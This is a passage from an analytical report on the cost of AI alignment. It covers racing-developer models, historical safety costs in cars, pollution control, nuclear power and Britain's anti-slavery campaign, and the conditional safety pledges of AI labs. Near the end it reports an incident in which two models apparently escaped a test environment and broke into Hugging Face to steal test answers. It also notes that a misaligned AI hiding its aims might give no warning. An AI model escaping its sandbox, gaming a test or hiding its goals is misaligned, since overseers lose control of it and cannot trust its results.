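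These percentages rest on judgments and assumptions, not measurements of the AI industry. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose exactly 50%. The contest has to explain most of the incentive at the margin because the other two forces, impatience and disregard for the other labs, are too weak to produce the speed Gan assumed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, those two forces alone would make labs go faster than Gan assumed, so no contest of any strength fits.

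Gan's model doesn't include the cost of alignment, but it can be used to calculate how much a delay lowers the payoff. Suppose a safety measure makes the 18 months 10% longer, or twice as long. If the rivals' speed stays the same, Gan's payoff formula shows how much the measure would have to reduce the danger to be worthwhile.

| Delay | Cut needed in a lab's own hazard if it delays alone | Cut needed in total hazard if all three delay together |
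|---|---|---|
| 10% longer (1.8 months) | 11% | 0.3% |
| Twice as long (18 months) | 96% | 3% |

A lab acting alone might well accept the shorter delay, since many safety measures could plausibly remove about 11% of the danger. It would accept the longer delay only for a nearly perfect solution. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the shorter delay still requires a cut in danger of about 11%, but a lab acting alone would refuse the longer one even if safety measures removed all the danger from its own work. If the same rule bound all three labs, the longer delay would require a cut of about 16% at that risk. Of these models, Gan's gives the clearest reason to think that developers could absorb a 10% overhead voluntarily and a doubled cost only together. That result rests on one set of invented numbers and concerns delay rather than expense.

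### Does a greater danger stop the race?

Shah expected fear of extinction to make developers careful, but the models disagree about whether a greater danger slows a race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays level with safety knowledge, but if it gets ahead, both firms risk losing everything. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. When both firms race, profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than at the safe speed. If the risk of disaster is lower than that, neither firm will hold back for long. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If the risk is higher than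 (1 − *g*)α, slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.

The safe speed, *g*, is the closest thing to an overhead in this model. If safe development takes 1 + *h* times as long, *g* is 1/(1 + *h*), which is 0.91 for a 10% delay and 0.5 for a doubling. The next table uses α = 2 and β = 1, as Fudenberg and Koh do in their illustrations. It measures time in years and assumes a constant risk whenever the firms are ahead of safety.

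| Safe development takes | Restraint cannot last if the yearly risk is below | Permanent racing cannot last if the yearly risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 9% | 17% |
| Twice as long | 39% | 63% |

The percentages depend on the invented profit rates, but the comparison between the rows does not. Expressed as hazard rates, both cutoffs are 5.5 times as high for a doubling as for a 10% delay. Firms facing a 20% yearly risk would hold back for a 10% delay but race if the alternative were a doubling. In the model, safety knowledge arrives at the same speed however much firms spend, so the result applies to delays that spending cannot shorten.

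Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the paper's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence first, and the loser gets little or nothing. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same ruin. The expected loss from ruin is therefore the same whether a player deploys first or comes second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two.

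For example, suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the winner takes the whole prize, and the AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. A player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds $111 billion. If ruin would cost each player $1 trillion, deploying is worth the risk only when the prize exceeds $222 billion. If ruin would cost $100 trillion, that threshold rises to $11 trillion. The players still deploy above $111 billion in both cases. Tan calls the range between $111 billion and the prize that would justify the risk the "suicide region", and it widens as the loss from ruin grows. A player who thinks its rival is less careful has even more reason to hurry.

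The harm from ruin cancels out of the comparison only if the rival would otherwise deploy at the same moment with the same chance of ruin. If holding back meant that nobody deployed until the AI was safer, that harm would still count and would deter both players. Tan accepts something like this, noting that cooperation is stable in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the players can choose before the race begins. Tan's own model describes a race already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's restraint lowers the danger at once, and a rival that catches up may hold back too. So the disagreement is about whether one developer's caution changes what happens. It probably does if that developer has a clear lead, but if several developers are level, it does only if the others follow.

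Tan's players cannot choose between a cheap unaligned system and a more expensive aligned one, so the model doesn't show how much extra cost would be tolerable. The same is true of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which studies how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In that model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm that drops out still suffers from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

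### Does secrecy undo restraint?

Firms know more about their own unreleased systems than their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that secretly races for *L* months before anyone notices gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) months, where *g* is the speed of safe development as a fraction of racing speed. After six months of secrecy, the lead is a little over two weeks if safe development takes 10% longer, but three months if it takes twice as long. A larger overhead therefore gives cheaters a bigger lead, in addition to slowing honest firms more.

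Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, firms race even when they can see everything their rivals do, and if it is high enough, they hold back no matter how long a rival can hide what it is doing. In between, they hold back only if the delay before discovery is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal work.

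In the two-team race, by contrast, the teams were safest when they had no information. They choose their safety level only once, so information can frighten or tempt them, but they can't use it to respond to a rival's restraint. The information is also about how close the rival is, which can be a reason to hurry, rather than whether it has slowed down, which would be a reason to slow down too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work finding that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

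Better monitoring can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop for good but cannot slow down or restart. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is very low, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, both may stop immediately, but somewhat faster detection can prevent this, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still. This model doesn't include overhead either, since firms can be cautious only by stopping.

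### Would fewer developers be safer?

In most of the models, having fewer developers is safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift from safety to speed. In Gan's main version, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. That version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds danger instead, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

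Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The gap between developers may matter as much as their number. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, reports that safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when rivals are evenly matched. It can be lowest when one is slightly ahead, because the other can catch up by sacrificing safety. Helping a developer that is behind may therefore do harm if making a better system safe is expensive. If safety is cheap, helping can do good, because a developer that falls too far behind is most tempted to skimp on safety.

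All of this concerns the risk of a disaster during the race. The models give little or no weight to the other harms a single dominant developer could cause, except through the enmity term in the oldest model.

### Does dearer computing help?

Governments could try to slow a race by making computing more expensive. Jensen and colleagues modeled this with developers who buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. The result depends on three elasticities. A 1% increase in the computing used for performance raises performance by β%, and a 1% increase in the computing used for safety raises safety by α%. Safety falls by θ% when performance rises by 1%.

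More expensive computing makes identical developers safer if and only if θ > α/β. The paper's introduction states this condition backwards, but its formal claim and algebra match the version given here. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. If a developer doubles its computing for both purposes, the odds against a disaster are multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or about 0.84. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 7.6 to 1, so a higher price improves safety by making developers buy less computing for both purposes. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling both raises the odds to about 10.7 to 1, so a higher price reduces safety.

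The model doesn't specify an overhead, but the condition can be restated in terms of one. To keep safety constant, the ratio of safety computing to performance computing must change in proportion to performance computing raised to the power θβ/α − 1. More expensive computing helps exactly when that power is positive, that is, when the overhead grows with scale. With θ at 1.5, a 10% overhead becomes a doubled cost after performance computing has grown a hundredfold. With θ at 0.5, the same growth reduces the overhead to 1%. Nobody knows which value of θ is closer to the truth for advanced AI, and Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving many numerical cases rather than by proof.

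In their model, giving one developer cheap enough computing makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete. Smaller subsidies can make a safe outcome less likely, even if they go to the more safety-conscious developer, because its rival may respond by taking more risk. Jensen's summary suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that extra resources can reduce risk when there are few firms and increase it when there are many.

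### Changing the prize or binding everyone

If competition is the main problem, sharing the prize should help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a promise by developers, made in advance, to share extreme profits. In theory, this promise can guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off when no clear leader has emerged. In the two-team race, sharing would act much like lower enmity, and halving enmity reduced the chance of disaster from 50% to zero when the teams had no information. In Tan's model, giving the loser a quarter of the prize doubles the value at which players deploy, and giving it half removes the advantage of being first. Tan also finds that legal liability could prevent reckless deployment, but only if it were twice what each player would lose from ruin, which is far more than any company could pay after a global disaster.

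Open publication also removes the contest in Gan's model. If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and to any developer that refuses to pay for alignment.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research share to the very low level that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this kind of pressure may explain why companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since under a rule that binds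 everyone, no company has to choose for itself whether to hold back.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord does not limit speed, so each lab in the model still gains as much by going faster. To see what audits might achieve, Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

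The labs' response is probably exaggerated. At 25% and 75%, they have no computing left for customers, but they lose no revenue because the model doesn't include it. A real company would have to keep serving customers, so more safety research might leave it less computing to race with. The model also cannot represent an audit that finds a dangerous flaw and stops a release. The model is a good reason to doubt that audits alone would slow the race, but a weak basis for estimating how much they would improve safety.

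## What safety costs have other industries and countries borne?

The models of racing developers depend on assumed numbers, but other industries and countries have faced real safety costs. Some paid them for decades, and others found a way to avoid them. Published figures give these costs as shares of different amounts, such as the price of a car, a factory's sales or a nation's income, so most need converting before anyone can compare them with a 10% increase or a doubling in the cost of AI.

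### Car safety

Safety technology adds about 10% to the price of an American car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, has contractors take cars apart and estimate what each part costs to make. It then adds 51% for the manufacturer's fixed costs and the dealer's markup. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, combined these estimates for every model year from 1968 to 2019. In 2019, the technologies that the standards cover accounted for $2,428 of the average car's $26,385 price. That is 9.2% of the price, and it made the car 10.1% more expensive than it would have been without them. On light trucks, which are more expensive, they added 6.3%.

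About a third of the cost was voluntary, because manufacturers were already installing the equipment in some cars before NHTSA proposed requiring it. So the standards themselves added about 6.5%. These figures exclude equipment that every car had by 1965, such as windshield wipers, and newer features that no standard covered at the time, such as automatic braking.

The cost of meeting the safety standards rose slowly, from $352 per car in 1968 by an average of $41 a year, in 2019 dollars. The steepest yearly rise, $230 in 1994, was less than 1% of the price of a 2019 car. Buyers paid, but they also got much of the protection. Every manufacturer that sells cars in the United States has to certify that its cars meet the standards, so none could undercut the others by leaving out seat belts or avoid the rules by moving a factory abroad.

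### Pollution control

American factories spend a much smaller fraction on pollution control. In the Census Bureau's 2005 survey, it cost the average factory less than 0.5% of the value of its shipments, according to WRI's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*. In the ten industries with the highest costs, the average was about 3%. A news report, *US Manufacturers Paid More for Pollution Control*, gives 1.2% of value added, which excludes the materials and energy a factory buys. This roughly agrees with the survey figure, because materials and energy make up about 56% of the value of shipments, so 0.5% of shipments is about 1.1% of value added.

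Surveys of spending may miss part of the cost. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012) used nearly 1.2 million observations of factories from 1972 to 1993. Among polluting factories that survived, stricter air-quality rules were associated with about 2.6% lower productivity, so they needed about 2.7% more inputs for the same output.

Most studies find that little production moved abroad. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2014 review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, concluded that environmental rules had a negligible effect on the location of trade and investment compared with factors such as the quality of the local workforce. The 2017 version found short-run losses in polluting and energy-intensive industries, but they were small relative to general trends. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven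 effect*, found a clearer effect in US trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. They estimated that regulation changed the average industry's net imports by an amount equal to 10% of the total growth in trade.

This is weak evidence that an industry would not relocate if it alone faced a large overhead, because many foreign competitors were paying too. Japanese manufacturers also spent 1.2% of value added on pollution control, German and Korean ones slightly more, and Canadian ones 2.2%, so an American firm would have saved nothing on pollution control by moving to any of these countries. Dechezleprêtre and Sato warn that the effect could grow if countries' rules diverge.

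In 2009, the United States made its limit on lead in the air ten times as strict, while Mexico kept the old one. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) examines the effect on plants that recycle car batteries. The air near American plants became cleaner, but exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while it fell by 2% in comparable industries. The share of babies with low birth weight within two miles of those plants, initially 9.5%, rose by 2 percentage points relative to areas slightly farther away. By one estimate, the cost of meeting the new American limit was $9.6 million a year for 14 plants, or about $690,000 each.

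### Nuclear power

The cost of building American nuclear plants more than doubled, but experts disagree about how much of the increase was due to safety rules. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke) uses these data to compare American reactors finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island with those under construction at the time. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke mainly blames regulators for applying new safety requirements to half-built plants, which then needed expensive rework. Pielke also notes that costs rose less in France.

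These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects to this measure and accuses Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively. For the American plants, including interest makes the increase larger. Suppose a plant used to take six years to build, with spending spread evenly over that time and interest at 8%. The average dollar is spent three years before the plant is finished, so interest adds 26% to the cost. If construction takes 2.2 times as long, that gap grows to 6.6 years and interest adds 66%. Together with the rise in overnight costs, this makes the total cost 3.7 times what it was.

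The price of electricity rises by less than the cost of construction, because it also covers fuel, staff and maintenance. In an interview published by the Belfer Center, an expert explains that these other costs are fairly stable, so construction largely determines whether nuclear electricity is cheap. If construction accounts for 60% of the cost of electricity, a 2.8-fold increase in construction costs makes the electricity about 2.1 times as expensive.

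Safety rules can't explain all of the rise in nuclear plant costs. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes a government report that costs rose 15–20% in the year to March 1968, long before the accident. Safety requirements were one cause, but wages and materials alone added about 6%. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of a containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and it attributes only part of that increase to safety rules. It also found that workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* adds that later plants cost more than the first plant of the same design, even though practice should have made them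 cheaper.

The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* explains why it is hard to separate the effect of regulation on nuclear power's cost from the effects of bad management and design choices. Some rules were also clearly justified, for example by a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation, but says that progressives who support nuclear power tend to deny that rules made it much more expensive, while progressives who oppose it say the rules did.

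The 180% increase is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what safety rules added. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978 and built other kinds of power plants instead, partly because of this increase and partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Orders had already collapsed before the accident.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

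Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes this as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It estimates that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave 0.23% of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

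Most of the cost was business Britain gave up. The navy, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05% of national income, and compensation to slave owners cost 0.09%. Losing the slave trade cost 0.55%, reduced exports to the British West Indies 0.54%, higher sugar prices 0.24%, lost sugar shipping 0.23%, reduced exports to West Africa 0.17%, and lost customs revenue 0.08%. These items add up to 1.95%, which is more than the published total, so that total probably leaves out the exports to West Africa.

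An overhead on AI, as a share of national income, is the percentage overhead multiplied by AI's share of national income. Doubling the cost of AI would therefore take 1.78% of national income if spending on AI already made up 1.78% of it, while a 10% overhead would take that much only if AI made up 17.8%. Britain's example suggests that a rich country could afford even a doubled cost while AI is a small part of its economy.

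Britain bore nearly all of this cost. Slave traders escaped the navy by sailing under another country's flag. An average of 525,000 people per decade still crossed the Atlantic as slaves between 1811 and 1850, down from 771,000 in the 1790s. In the first 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850.

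Kaufmann and Pape think domestic politics kept the campaign going. Its core supporters were Protestants outside the established church, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption of English life and sometimes held the balance of power in Parliament. A study by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), likewise found that principle was the main influence on votes about whether to end the naval patrols. Other countries' refusal to help may have strengthened Britain's resolve by making the campaign a matter of national pride.

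### Sugar at a 70% premium

The same Parliament was less patient with a cost closer to a doubling. After Britain freed the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s, colonial sugar had to compete with cheaper foreign sugar, most of it slave-grown, which a high import duty kept out of British shops. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (Absell 2025) gives the duties both in shillings per hundredweight and as percentages of the price, so we can calculate the prices for the early 1840s.

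| | Colonial sugar | Foreign sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Price before duty | 32s | 19s |
| Duty | 25s | 66s |
| Price after duty | 57s | 85s |

Before duty, colonial sugar cost about 70% more than foreign sugar. The difference in production costs was probably smaller, because the duty let colonial planters charge more and the end of forced labor in 1838 had caused a shortage. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that protecting colonial sugar cost British consumers £5–5.5 million a year between 1835 and 1846, or roughly 1.5% of national income.

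Sugar prices rose to a 20-year high, and in 1846 the government proposed to phase out the difference in duties. Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition to the change, told Parliament that nearly everyone in England would cheerfully pay an extra penny per pound to avoid encouraging slavery. Parliament voted against him by 265 to 135. The foreign duty fell to 21s that August, only 7s above the colonial duty, too little to offset a price difference of 13s. By 1854 the duties were equal.

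In 1850, however, Parliament rejected a motion to withdraw the naval squadron from West Africa. Britain kept paying for patrols against the slave trade while it bought more sugar from countries that used slaves. The patrols cost a tiny fraction of national income, and few voters would have noticed the expense, but the price of sugar affected every household.

### When people accepted the cost

The table puts the cases side by side.

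| Case | Added cost | Who paid | What enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety, since 1968 (Simons) | 10% of the price without it | Car buyers | Standards for all cars sold in the US | The cost lasted |
| Pollution control, 2005 (WRI) | Under 0.5% of sales, or 3% in the costliest industries | Manufacturers and their customers | National laws, with similar costs for many rivals | The cost lasted, and little production moved |
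| Lead limits for battery recyclers, since 2009 (Tanaka and colleagues) | About $690,000 a year per plant | Recycling firms | US law ten times as strict as Mexico's | Exports to Mexico quadrupled |
| Nuclear plants finished after 1979 (Pielke) | Up to 180% of construction cost, from all causes | Utilities and their customers | Federal regulators | New orders stopped |
| Slave trade, 1808–67 (Kaufmann and Pape) | 1.78% of national income | Most of British society | The navy, treaties and threats | Britain persisted until the trade ended |
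| Free-grown sugar, until 1846 (Absell) | About 70% of the foreign price | British consumers | Import duties | Parliament gave up after about a decade |

The cases close to a doubling in cost went badly, and the clearest lasting success is close to 10%. But six cases can't establish a threshold, and they are not a random sample. Governments rarely adopt rules they expect to double a price, so there are few such cases to study. Safety rules that people tolerate are also more likely to be studied, because they last long enough for someone to measure them.

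The cases also differed in whether companies could avoid the rules. Car makers could not escape the standards by moving, and their rivals had to meet them too. Battery recyclers could move somewhere cheaper, and they did, even though many industries would consider the cost of complying modest. The sugar duty shows that a border measure can protect even a 70% premium if the government is willing to keep the measure in place. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also required its members to ban imports of those chemicals from countries that had not joined. Its task was easier than Britain's with sugar because relatively few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes.

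Substitutes can also work against safety. A utility that found nuclear power too expensive could build a coal plant, but a driver who objected to the price of airbags could not buy a new car without them. Timing also mattered, because car makers had decades to absorb a 10% cost while nuclear builders had to change half-finished plants.

People probably accepted these costs more readily because they could see the harm. Drivers knew about car crashes, and the extra money they spent protected their own families. Britain's campaign is the main exception, since the people it helped lived far away and its supporters lost money. It depended on an unusually committed movement that happened to hold political power at the right time.

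### How AI differs

AI is much easier to move than batteries or sugar, because a customer can use a model on the other side of the world without noticing. A country could still treat AI as it treats cars, and require every system sold to its residents to be aligned. This would protect developers from cheaper imports if they pay the overhead. But it wouldn't stop the sale of unaligned AI elsewhere, and unlike a car without seat belts, unaligned AI might harm people outside the country where it is used. Britain's sugar duty had the same weakness, since merchants shipped the cheaper foreign sugar to continental Europe instead.

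Society would also have less time to respond. Sugar production in the slave economies took about 35 years to triple, whereas weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew more than fortyfold in one year. If AI makes the whole economy grow faster, the compounding losses from a doubled cost could become serious within a decade, before a political movement like Britain's had time to form.

Military value also makes restraint harder. Kaufmann and Pape point out that a state concerned only with power would refuse any cost that made its rivals relatively richer, and Britain paid such a cost for sixty years. But by the late 1830s the main remaining importers of slaves were Brazil and the Spanish colony of Cuba, and neither could threaten Britain. Britain was more cautious with France. In 1845, after searches of merchant ships angered the French, it agreed to suspend the treaty that allowed the searches. A government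 that expected unaligned AI to give an equally strong rival a military advantage would be under much more pressure to abandon restraint.

The harm from AI may also be hard to see in time. Engineers can crash a test car, and nuclear regulators could learn from the accidents at Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island because the industry and the public survived both. A misaligned AI that hides its aims might give no comparable warning before doing irreversible damage. Governments can act on harms that most people never see. Parliament acted against the slave trade even though most Britons never saw a slave ship. But Britons knew the trade existed, while people still disagree about whether advanced AI would try to take control.

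A large overhead is easier to bear when prices fall quickly, as they do for AI. A doubled cost might only return buyers to the prices they paid four to eight months earlier. Buyers of nuclear power and free-grown sugar had no such fall in prices to offset the added cost.

Enforcement could also be easier for AI than it was for the slave trade. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only a few companies train the leading models. A slave trader needed only one country willing to lend its flag, but a developer that lost access to advanced chips would struggle to find another supplier. British patrols at sea left much of the slave trade intact for decades. It ended only after Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867 enforced their own bans under British pressure, which suggests that control works best where a trade depends on a few parties. For AI, that applies to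 training new models. Once someone steals or publishes a trained model, others can run copies with far fewer chips.

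## Do today's institutions make AI developers bear safety costs?

Chipmaking is concentrated, which gives governments a way to enforce rules on AI, but few rules yet require developers to spend much on alignment. The most detailed safety promises come from the companies themselves, and each company can rewrite its own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

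Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. On this view, if one developer stopped to install safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of these possible future consequences, which it acknowledged had not yet occurred.

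The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing filters and security to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry protect such a model against even well-funded attackers, but it won't promise to meet that standard alone. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

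People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the company's rewrite of the policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong, an online forum, said that Anthropic had plainly presented the policy as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

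An appendix to the new policy ties Anthropic's safeguards to its competitors' conduct. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
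| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first promise limits the delay to the length of Anthropic's lead. A two-month lead would cover a 10% overhead but not a doubled cost, and with no lead, the first promise requires no delay. The second promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. Neither promise therefore covers a close race against one careless rival, where the overhead would put Anthropic at the greatest competitive disadvantage. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it has not committed to that.

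These conditions may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) explains that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Even if its next model does, the promise to delay would require clear evidence that no other developer was close, and Anthropic had tied with OpenAI for first place on one broad index of capability only a month before its statement to regulators.

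Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. If Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, it must show a nearly complete version to an independent reviewer, who publishes an assessment. But Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026.

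OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. So each of the three companies has warned that it may not bear a large overhead alone.

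An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to apply these policies. Two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

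### How much do developers spend on safety?

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that developers invest tens to hundreds of times as much in capability as in safety. Safety spending would be 5% of capability spending if the ratio were twenty, and 0.5% if it were two hundred. With a range this wide, the estimate is only a rough order of magnitude.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety. A company could classify training that makes a model follow instructions as safety spending or not, and monitoring may appear in the accounts as an operating cost. OpenAI's monitoring added about 20% to its computing in August 2026. If the company counted that monitoring as safety, its safety spending would be well above the range for investment.

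Companies have also promised more than they delivered. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

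Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose changing these incentives through the tax system, with a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers to buy secure AI, and a rule that takes benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work. If the government refunded a fraction *t* of all alignment costs, the developer's overhead would fall from *h* to (1 − *t*)*h*. A 50% credit would reduce a 10% overhead to 5%, and a 100% overhead (a doubled cost) to 50%. Reducing a 100% overhead to 10% would take a 90% credit. Taxpayers would pay the rest, so the cost to society would stay the same, but an American company would not fall behind foreign rivals for being careful. A credit limited to research would not cover monitoring and other costs that arise on every task.

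Karnofsky thinks developers can achieve a lot without spending much. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argues that a company at the frontier can invent safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. One of his examples is Anthropic's weapons filters. The computing they need has since fallen to about 1% of what a large model uses. He also thinks a responsible company can attract better staff, which pressures its competitors to improve, and can show the public what its most powerful models can do.

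Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives some evidence for the effect on hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. After a few had done so, he writes, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This resembles Christiano's argument that engineers' preferences could help close a small gap. But Amodei and Karnofsky both have an interest in the conclusion. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, which gives him a large financial stake.

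Karnofsky is much less optimistic about voluntary restraint. He says too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He therefore doesn't think the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer to slow down together but nobody dares to go first. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. Cheap safety measures can spread by imitation, but he sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without government rules that apply to everyone.

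### The leaders' statement and the White House Accord

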